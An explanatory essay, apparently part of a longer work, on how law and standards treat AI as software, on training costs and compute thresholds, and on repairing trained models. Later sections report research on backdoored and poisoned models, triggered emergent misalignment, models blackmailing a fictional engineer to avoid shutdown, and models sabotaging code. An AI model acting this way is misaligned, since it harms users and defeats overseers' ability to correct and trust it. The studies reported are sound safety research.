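The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on AI that do not apply to other software, so its definition of AI has to exclude most software. The first draft, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, defined an AI system as software developed with any of the techniques on an attached list. The list was long and included general statistical methods.

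The final text of the EU AI Act dropped both the word "software" and the list of techniques. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". To meet goals that may be stated or unstated, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs, which may be decisions, recommendations, content or predictions, must be able to affect the physical world or a digital one. Most of this definition would also fit a thermostat, but the requirement that the system infer how to generate outputs separates AI from other software.

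Recital 12, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, says the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and exclude systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The written spam filter is such a system. But the recital also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, in which people encode facts and rules and the system reasons from them, so the definition covers some written programs as well as trained ones. An expert system for medical diagnosis, for example, can be AI under the Act even though it has no learned weights.

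In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. Because the definition says that a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, the guidelines treat adaptiveness as optional, so a model with frozen weights still qualifies. They exclude four kinds of system, even if these infer in a narrow sense: aids to mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics, and simple predictions such as forecasting tomorrow's price from the historical average. Their example of a heuristic is a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions by rules of thumb that people wrote. On that reasoning, Stockfish, which used to judge positions by such rules, came within the definition when its developers added a neural network.

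The learned spam filter is a borderline case under the guidelines. They give a spam detector trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system that learns from data. But the filter fits a weighted sum to its examples by reducing the squared errors, which statisticians have called linear regression for more than a century. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression among the well-established methods that do not go beyond basic data processing. The filter is AI if that passage is read as excluding regression only when it serves to speed up some other calculation, but a broader reading would exclude the filter.

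This matters little for spam filtering but more for lending, because the Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and many lenders have long calculated credit scores by logistic regression. A bank could face many duties or none under this part of the Act, depending on how a court reads one paragraph of non-binding guidance. The difficulty arises only with simple systems. No one doubts that a chatbot infers, and the Act has a separate category for the large models behind chatbots, with extra duties that depend partly on how much computation was used to train them.

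### Two American agencies with different readers

The plainest official statement that AI is software comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on the agency's blog, Lai and Spring complain of mysticism about how AI works and state that "AI is a type of software system". They want AI makers to follow the agency's existing principles for all software. Those principles make security a core requirement from a product's conception to its retirement, and customers should get that security with little setup and at no extra cost.

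They complain that AI engineers have skipped ordinary precautions. They say programs that open model files should guard against code hidden in them, and engineers should give publicly known weaknesses standard identification numbers, as other software makers do. They add that a product's list of components should include its models and the data they depend on, "since AI is software".

Lai and Spring also argue from how attackers behave. An attacker who wants an AI system to misread what a camera sees can design an image that fools the model, or break into the computer through a known vulnerability in the ordinary code and change the output directly. The second method is already common, so defences specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. This is sound advice about priorities, but it doesn't depend on the model being software, since it would also apply to a camera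 or a database attached to an insecure computer.

Lai and Spring also concede some differences. They call images that fool a model "practically different" from the bad inputs that programmers already check for, even if the idea is similar. A program can reject a date in the thirteenth month because its specification lists twelve, but an image that fools a model may be valid. Lai and Spring add that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, so a cautious organisation would restrict access to the model as strictly as access to the data.

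The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, with an appendix on how these risks differ from those of "traditional software". Several items on its list will be familiar from the spam filter. Changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter how the system performs, as when the programmer added the museum message and every score changed. The data may not represent the situation in which people use the system, and there may be no right answer to compare it with. Testers may find it hard even to decide what to test. NIST says that in all but the simplest cases, developers cannot document their work to the standard people expect of traditional engineering.

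Some of the differences NIST lists are matters of degree. NIST warns that AI may need more frequent maintenance because the world changes and no longer matches the training data. But both filters get worse if spammers switch from "free" to "complimentary". NIST's appendix covers such cases because it describes its risks as "new or increased".

The two agencies disagree less than their wording suggests. NIST describes AI's billions of decision points as "housed within more traditional software applications", and it refers readers to its own guide to secure software development. CISA is writing for engineers who may think that the old precautions don't apply to them. In its appendix, NIST explains why those precautions will not cover everything, for organisations that already take them. NIST says earlier guidance did not adequately address problems such as harmful bias, theft of a model through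 repeated queries, and the use of a model outside the field it was trained for.

### One catalogue of controls for both views

NIST has since had to write security guidance that treats AI as software but also covers risks that traditional software doesn't have. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as limits on who may change a file, that many organisations already use. In August 2025 the institute proposed overlays for AI, which adapt the catalogue to the technology by adding, changing or removing controls. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) quotes the concept paper as describing risks "distinct from traditional software". *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), the slides from the institute's online presentation a month later, says the controls would "largely be similar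 to those required for any type of software".

The slides give a hypothetical example in which someone deliberately corrupts a model so that it misbehaves or contains a hidden backdoor. This risk is on a list of risks unique to generative AI, but every proposed control comes from the existing catalogue. An organisation would limit access to the model, record and approve changes, check files for tampering, monitor the system and vet suppliers, then look for gaps.

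Existing software controls may leave a gap. A tampering check can confirm that the file of weights is the one the developer approved, but it can't detect bad examples that someone slipped into the training data before the weights existed. The old controls protect the file, and the new work concerns how its contents were produced. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the same division, with methods similar to those for any software and modifications for unique risks.

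NIST has renamed the project. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) records the change on 20 October and says that the institute has not altered documents it had already issued. The project still has the same kinds of controls, planned uses and parts to protect, which include training data and weights. Existing laws also remain unchanged, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

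The order could still have legal effects, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December, some federal agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### An export rule that gave two answers

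The clearest example of classification by purpose is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2025, would have required companies to obtain a licence before sending the most advanced chips or model weights abroad. Its background section describes AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations", but the rule places their weights in a category other than software.

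The bureau classed model weights as technology rather than software when it gave them a new US export control code, 4E091. The first character of a code gives the field (4 for computers), and the second gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). The export regulations define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A file of numbers fits the definition of technology better, at least when considered apart from the code that runs it.

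The bureau had practical reasons to consider a model's trained weights separately from its code. It observed that the architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, and that they produce meaningless output without the weights. A thief who copies the weights avoids the long and expensive training, can send the file anywhere at once, and can more easily remove the safeguards trained into the model. The bureau wanted to control the one component that a hostile government could not easily obtain another way, and a control on "AI software" in general would have covered a great deal of code that anyone can already get.

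Because the letter E classified the weights as technology, they also fell under a rule that applies inside the United States. Under the export regulations, a company that shows technology or source code to a foreign national in the country has made an export, but showing that person a compiled program does not count. Because AI companies employ many foreign engineers, the bureau exempted people who work for firms with headquarters in the United States or in any of 18 friendly countries and territories.

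The entry covered only a narrow group of models, those trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. It did not apply to weights that a developer had published, because restricting them would achieve nothing when a rival could download them. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best published one, because a rival had no reason to steal them. Customers abroad could still use American models over the internet without new restrictions, since sending a question to a model does not move its weights.

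The rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but shortly before that date the bureau announced that it would rescind and later replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The bureau was slow to rescind it formally. In July 2026, the official record of the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) linked to a planned action with "Rescinding" in its title, but still had no note that the rule had been rescinded.

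According to the Congressional Research Service, an executive order of June 2026 created a new category of "covered frontier models" and expanded voluntary security oversight without introducing licensing. The order is not an export control and does not replace 4E091. Because it uses its own category, it does not have to classify advanced models as software or technology.

### How far the purpose decides

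Purpose seems to explain these classifications, since each makes its rule cover roughly what the rule was meant to address. The opposite classifications would not have done so. If trained networks were not programs in patent law, an applicant could escape the exclusion by training a network to do a task instead of writing a program for it. If the AI Act covered all software, every payroll program in Europe would need to be checked against it. If CISA had said that AI was not software, it would have given careless engineers an excuse. A licence requirement for all AI code would have burdened exporters without doing much to restrict access to the technology.

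A rule's purpose only partly explains how courts and agencies classify AI under it, however. The High Court and the Court of Appeal applied the same exclusion to the same network, under the same guidance, and disagreed about whether it was a program. The Supreme Court adopted a broad definition partly because it wanted a rule that would outlast present-day computers, but also because of the convention's wording and out of respect for the European Patent Office. The passage on regression in the Commission's guidelines is hard to explain by purpose at all, since an unfair credit score harms the applicant equally whether it comes from an old method or a new one.

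The classification of AI under one rule is therefore weak evidence of its classification under another. A company could consistently accept in a British patent dispute that its model is a program and argue that American export law should treat the model's weights as technology. It could not rely on either position in an injury claim under the EU's new product liability law, which counts software, including AI, as a product so that people can claim compensation when it harms them.

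## What training costs and why it matters to regulators

After the programmer changed line 1 of the written spam filter, a computer could rebuild the program in well under a second. A very large program may take hours to build, but machines do that work unattended, so programmers rebuild whenever they want to try a change. The learned filter can be retrained just as quickly, since its training takes only a few dozen multiplications. Training the simple chatbot in the nanochat project costs about $100, while training the most expensive commercial models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training is expensive only when the model is large, so the cost of rebuilding distinguishes only large models from ordinary programs.

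### Estimating the cost of a training run

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Predicting a token takes about two FLOPs per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

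The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 26 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $53 million. With 16,000 chips, the run lasts about ten weeks.

The last two inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars in the same way for the research group Epoch AI. They start from a chip's peak speed, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of it and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under those assumptions, the Llama run would cost between $46 million and $213 million. Their percentages are for a chip with slower memory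 and connections than the best chips have, so $53 million is plausible for Meta, but it is only a rough figure.

### What the published figures include

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a training run is to use the price of renting the chips, but large developers often own theirs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) therefore also calculates how much value the chips lose during the run, adds 23% for the network that connects them, and adds the cost of energy. By the rental method, the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the same research, also counts the researchers' pay. With pay included, hardware makes up 47% to 67% of the development cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The summary forecast that the largest runs would cost more than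 $1 billion by 2027.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. The most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The peak cost has about doubled each year, a little slower than the earlier trend. The true peak may be higher, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders have to estimate the computation from the hardware, or even from the model's test scores.

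All these figures, except the one that includes staff costs, cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a company also pays for trial runs, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with this earlier spending at three companies, using stock-market filings for the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai and their own estimate for OpenAI.

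| Company and period | Spending | What it covers | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Computing for research and development | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, four quarters to September 2025 | $141 million | The same | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, four quarters to June 2025 | $216 million | The same, from outside suppliers | 12.3% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | All computing and infrastructure | Not known |

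The last row, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is a total for the whole company, so it is a poor guide to the cost of any one model. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

### What follows from the expense

High training costs keep the number of developers small. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. A regulator who wants to supervise the most capable models can therefore start with a short list of firms. This would not work for software in general, because anyone with a laptop can write it.

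Training also gives regulators a chance to act before anyone has used the model. The developer must decide beforehand how many chips to use and for how long, and the longest runs exceed 100 days. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the order required reports from developers of very large models and from cloud companies whose clusters had fast connections between machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 of the chips in Denain and Wu's calculation would reach that speed. Running at 40% of their peak, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. Such a cluster is hard to hide, but the paper points out that nobody had verified whether cloud companies could reliably tell what their customers were using one for.

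The expense gives a developer a reason to keep a faulty model, because a replacement would cost about as much again and take months, during which a competitor might release something better. It is less clear how often developers keep a faulty model for this reason. Denain and Wu list unreleased models among the ordinary costs of research, so companies do discard some. But an experiment that used 1% of the budget is easier to abandon than a model that a company has promised its customers, and further training may hide or reduce the fault for much less than a replacement would cost.

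Finally, outsiders cannot rebuild a large model to check it. With some open-source programs, a suspicious user can compile the published code and compare the result, byte by byte, with the program the developer distributes. But repeating the Llama run would cost tens of millions of dollars, and for most leading models, an auditor's first obstacle would be secrecy. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four.

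### The thresholds now in force

The EU, California and New York all use training computation to decide which models deserve special attention. At the rates in the Llama example, reaching their thresholds would cost the following amounts.

| Training compute | Approximate cost | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | EU: a sign that the model is general-purpose |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | EU: a presumption of "high impact capabilities" |
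| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | California and New York: a "frontier model" |

Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above the main European threshold and well below the American one.

The lowest figure is only indicative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model must also be able to generate text, speech, images or video. The next figure is a presumption in the AI Act itself, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Developers of models in this class must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

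The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give developers two ways to estimate their compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example of each, and together they show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, as the rule of thumb gives, and falls just short of the lowest threshold. A model with only 1 billion parameters exceeds that threshold, at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it for 370,000 chip-hours.

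California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bases a developer's duties on the computation used to train its model and on its annual revenue. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A well-funded start-up with less revenue is therefore exempt from this additional requirement, even if its model is as large as OpenAI's.

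New York's law originally measured a developer's size by its spending on computing, and covered companies that had spent over $100 million to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment replaced that measure with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model in the same words as California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

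Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a similar law, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Congress could still override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft bill that would do so for three years.

### A fixed number in a moving field

The main complaint about these thresholds is that they are fixed while training gets cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles every six months, which is about fourfold growth a year. If spending grows only 2.5-fold a year, each operation becomes about 1.6 times cheaper annually, and the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP falls from $14 million to about $3.4 million in three years. A threshold meant for a few very large firms then begins to cover medium-sized ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates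 that about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the forecast rises from 2 to 81.

A fixed threshold can also miss risky models. Before the governor vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, critics feared that it would end up covering routine work while overlooking smaller, more efficiently trained models with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

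Lawmakers have provided for updates, with little result so far. The European Commission can and should amend its threshold as technology changes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Eight months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

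California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. It must consider whether developers can know before training that a definition will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute thresholds remain in use despite criticism because they meet these criteria. A test of dangerous abilities would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can run it before the model is trained.

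### Cheaper ways to a capable model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, and many readers concluded that AI was not really expensive. The figure is believable by the rule of thumb. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the Llama run and a third of the EU's main threshold.

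But DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million, which is still cheap by American standards. The case is stronger evidence against the claim that only a few giant companies can build a strong model than against the claim that training is expensive.

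A company can also save money through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. They suggest that copying may explain why MiniMax spent a larger share of its budget on final runs, since it had less to discover itself. But Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to show much. New York's original law expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The amended definition has no such clause, so a distilled model may be nearly as capable as a frontier model without legally counting as one.

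*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, discusses how developers can also stay below a compute threshold by fine-tuning an existing model. California and New York add the compute used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, while the EU generally treats a modified model as new only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

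The hardest case is computation after training. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better with more time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model trained below a threshold match one trained above it. It adds that a model of GPT-4's generation probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, because the gains level off unless researchers find a way to extend them. As a possible fix, it suggests a lower threshold of around 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose later training helps them benefit from long reasoning.

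*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) would instead convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training. In its example, a thousandfold excess counts as roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, taking a model from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. The paper adds that few developers would avoid the law this way, since they would pay for the extra computation each time someone used the model. The conversion also loses the main advantage of a training threshold, which is that a developer knows the size of a training run beforehand. Customers may decide later how much computation the model uses per answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

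### The price of one change

Large software projects can cost as much as large models. In 2005 the FBI abandoned a case-management system, Virtual Case File, after spending about $170 million on it, three times the estimate for the Llama run. Total cost therefore doesn't distinguish AI from software, and organisations sometimes discard expensive programs too.

Most of a software budget pays people to write and test code, which remains available for editing. If a $53 million program gives doctors a wrong dose because of one bad line, a programmer can correct the line and rebuild the program for a few dollars. Finding the fault and testing the repair may cost far more, especially in a medical product, but nobody has to pay for the other lines again. If a model gives the wrong dose because of one bad document in its training data, the developer can easily delete the document but must then train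 the model again. That takes the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and costs the same $53 million whether the developer removes one document or replaces half the data.

Developers seldom pay that price to correct one mistake, because they can fine-tune the existing model instead. By the same rule of thumb, fine-tuning the Llama model on 10 million tokens takes about 17 chip-hours, or $34. A regulator can reasonably use the $53 million training cost to decide whom to supervise, but one who wants a mistake corrected needs to know what fine-tuning can achieve at that lower cost.

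## Whether a trained model can be repaired

A foundation model can be modified after training has finished, although people who contrast AI with software sometimes say it can't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and each one involved further training. Making a change that works like a good software patch is much harder. A good patch removes the fault on every input, leaves the rest of the program unchanged, and is small enough for a programmer to read and test.

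Suppose a chatbot tells parents that the maximum dose of a children's painkiller is double the correct amount, because one document in its training data contained a misprint. The developer can respond in several ways, from adding a sentence to the chatbot's instructions to withdrawing the model.

### Instructions and filters

The quickest remedy is a line in the system prompt that states the correct dose. It takes minutes to write and slightly lengthens every request. The line doesn't change the model's weights, so products that other firms have built on the model still have the fault. In the developer's own product, it makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model may still give the old figure when a parent asks in another language or wants a dose worked out from a child's weight. To find out whether the line works, the developer has to ask the question in many ways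 and count the wrong answers.

OpenAI used this remedy on a less serious fault. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes several attempts to stop this. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could choose, later accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The training for that personality had tended to score answers higher when they mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers as training examples may have helped it spread.

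In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the faulty scoring and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress the goblins. The instruction left the model's weights unchanged, so deleting it brings the goblins back, and OpenAI published a command that does this for users who want them.

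An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. A rule that blocks any answer containing both the painkiller's name and the wrong figure is ordinary source code, which a programmer can read, test and patch. But the rule will miss the same overdose given in spoonfuls, and it will block an answer that warns parents about the misprint. A trained filter can catch more wordings, but it also makes mistakes.

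### Fine-tuning, and changes that spread

To change the model itself, the developer can write a few hundred questions about the painkiller, with correct answers, and fine-tune the model on them. The computing may cost tens of dollars, though writing and testing the examples costs more. Fine-tuning can change every weight or, with a method called LoRA, add new weights that affect every answer. Most answers will hardly change, but some may change a lot. The best-known evidence of this comes from an experiment with computer code.

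Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended expired medicines to a user who felt bored. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (hostile, deceptive or dangerous), compared with none before the fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this broader misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

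Models did not change in this way when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on examples in which the user had asked for the same insecure code, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the examples matters as well as their content. They also found that stopping the training early would not be a simple remedy.

A developer who corrects a dose uses good examples, so these results do not mean the correction will make the chatbot malicious. Experiments that try to repair a misaligned model are more relevant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned them again on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful answers. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they gave harmful answers again when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, a format that resembled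 the original bad examples.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect, and a developer who ran only the standard tests would have reported a complete repair. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. In another dataset, only the recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient. A model trained on it behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

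The spread is more predictable than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Testers can therefore start with prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, although a correlation of this size leaves many exceptions.

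Li and colleagues also looked for a general fix and did not find one. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. When they removed that pattern from a second model, which had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports partial success with a related method, applied while the model runs. The method reduced a model's rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, but the rate had been zero before the harmful fine-tuning.

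Some reports of easy repairs may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a misaligned model that seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then resisted a second round of bad training. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Fine-tuning has nevertheless stopped at least one serious kind of misbehaviour in the tests that revealed it. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work on the problem. No Claude model has chosen blackmail in that test since Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude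 why*. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that in one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour cut the rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the same examples cut it to 3%.

These results suggest that broad training can repair a model better than narrow training, but they cover only one kind of test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other experiments.

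### Editing the weights directly

A more targeted approach is to find the weights that hold one fact and change only those. ROME, a method published in 2022, treats part of a model as a table that links a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to information about it. It then changes the table so that the model gives a different answer about that subject.

The learned spam filter shows the difficulty on a small scale. With weights of 0.23 and 0.42, it gives the museum message, which has one "free" and one link, a score of 0.65. The smallest change that lowers this score to 0.40 takes 0.125 off each weight. The filter then sorts all five messages correctly, but message A, which is plainly spam, scores only 0.005 above the 0.5 line. If the programmer wants a safer margin and lowers the museum message's score to 0.30 in the same way, both spam messages go to the inbox.

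ROME makes more targeted changes, designed to disturb other subjects as little as possible. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME and later methods by making a series of edits to the same model, as a developer would. The table gives the results for a small reasoning model, as scores out of 100.

| Method | Edited fact, after one edit | Edited fact, after a series | Questions that depend on the edited fact, after a series | Unrelated questions, after a series |
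|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, a later method | 43 | 46 | 7.6 | 8 |
| SCR, which changes no weights | 85 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

After 100 ROME edits, the model's accuracy on reasoning tests was almost zero. AlphaEdit did little harm to reasoning, but it roughly halved the score on unrelated questions. It also did badly on questions that depend on the edited fact, so a chatbot might state the corrected dose but still use the old one in a calculation.

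SCR, which did best, stores corrections as text instead of editing the model. For each question, it adds any relevant corrections to the prompt. Answers take longer because the system has to search the stored corrections and the model has to process a longer prompt.

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. Some patterns of activity inside a model are strong and others are very weak. If σₖ measures the normal strength of pattern *k* over *n* inputs, and cₖ is the disturbance that an edit causes in it, the relative change is

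Rₖ = √n × |cₖ| / σₖ

The same disturbance therefore matters far more in a weak pattern. In one layer of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the strongest pattern was about 128 million times as strong as the weakest. Larger values of Rₖ were associated with worse results for ROME, but not reliably for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Unlearning

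Editing replaces one statement with another, whereas unlearning is supposed to leave the model as if it had never trained on certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success by comparison with retraining. If *D* is the training data and *F* is the part to forget, then

Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) ≈ Train(*D* without *F*)

The sign ≈ means that these two procedures produce models that are the same within a stated tolerance. The obvious way to check this is to retrain the model without *F*, which unlearning was meant to avoid.

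Yoon and colleagues argue that most work described as unlearning has a different aim, such as making a model refuse a question or making certain words less likely. A chatbot that refused to discuss painkillers would pass any test that only counted wrong doses. A chatbot retrained without the misprinted document would still discuss them, and might even give the wrong dose if it had another bad source. Such tests also fail to detect skills a model gained from the data. If a company trained a model on worked mathematics solutions it had no right to use, the model could stop reciting them and still be better at mathematics because of them.

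Suppressed material can come back. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little more fine-tuning, or merely rounding the weights to save memory, restored what a model had supposedly forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) links the return of such material after harmless fine-tuning to similarities in sentence structure. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) argue that testers need to examine a model's internal activity, because its outputs cannot show whether information has been deleted or only suppressed.

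Someone must also decide what belongs in *F*. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop models from reproducing songs and books. In one training dataset, text matching the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents. Copies of the lyrics also turn up where few people would think to look, such as in a computer program and a restaurant review.

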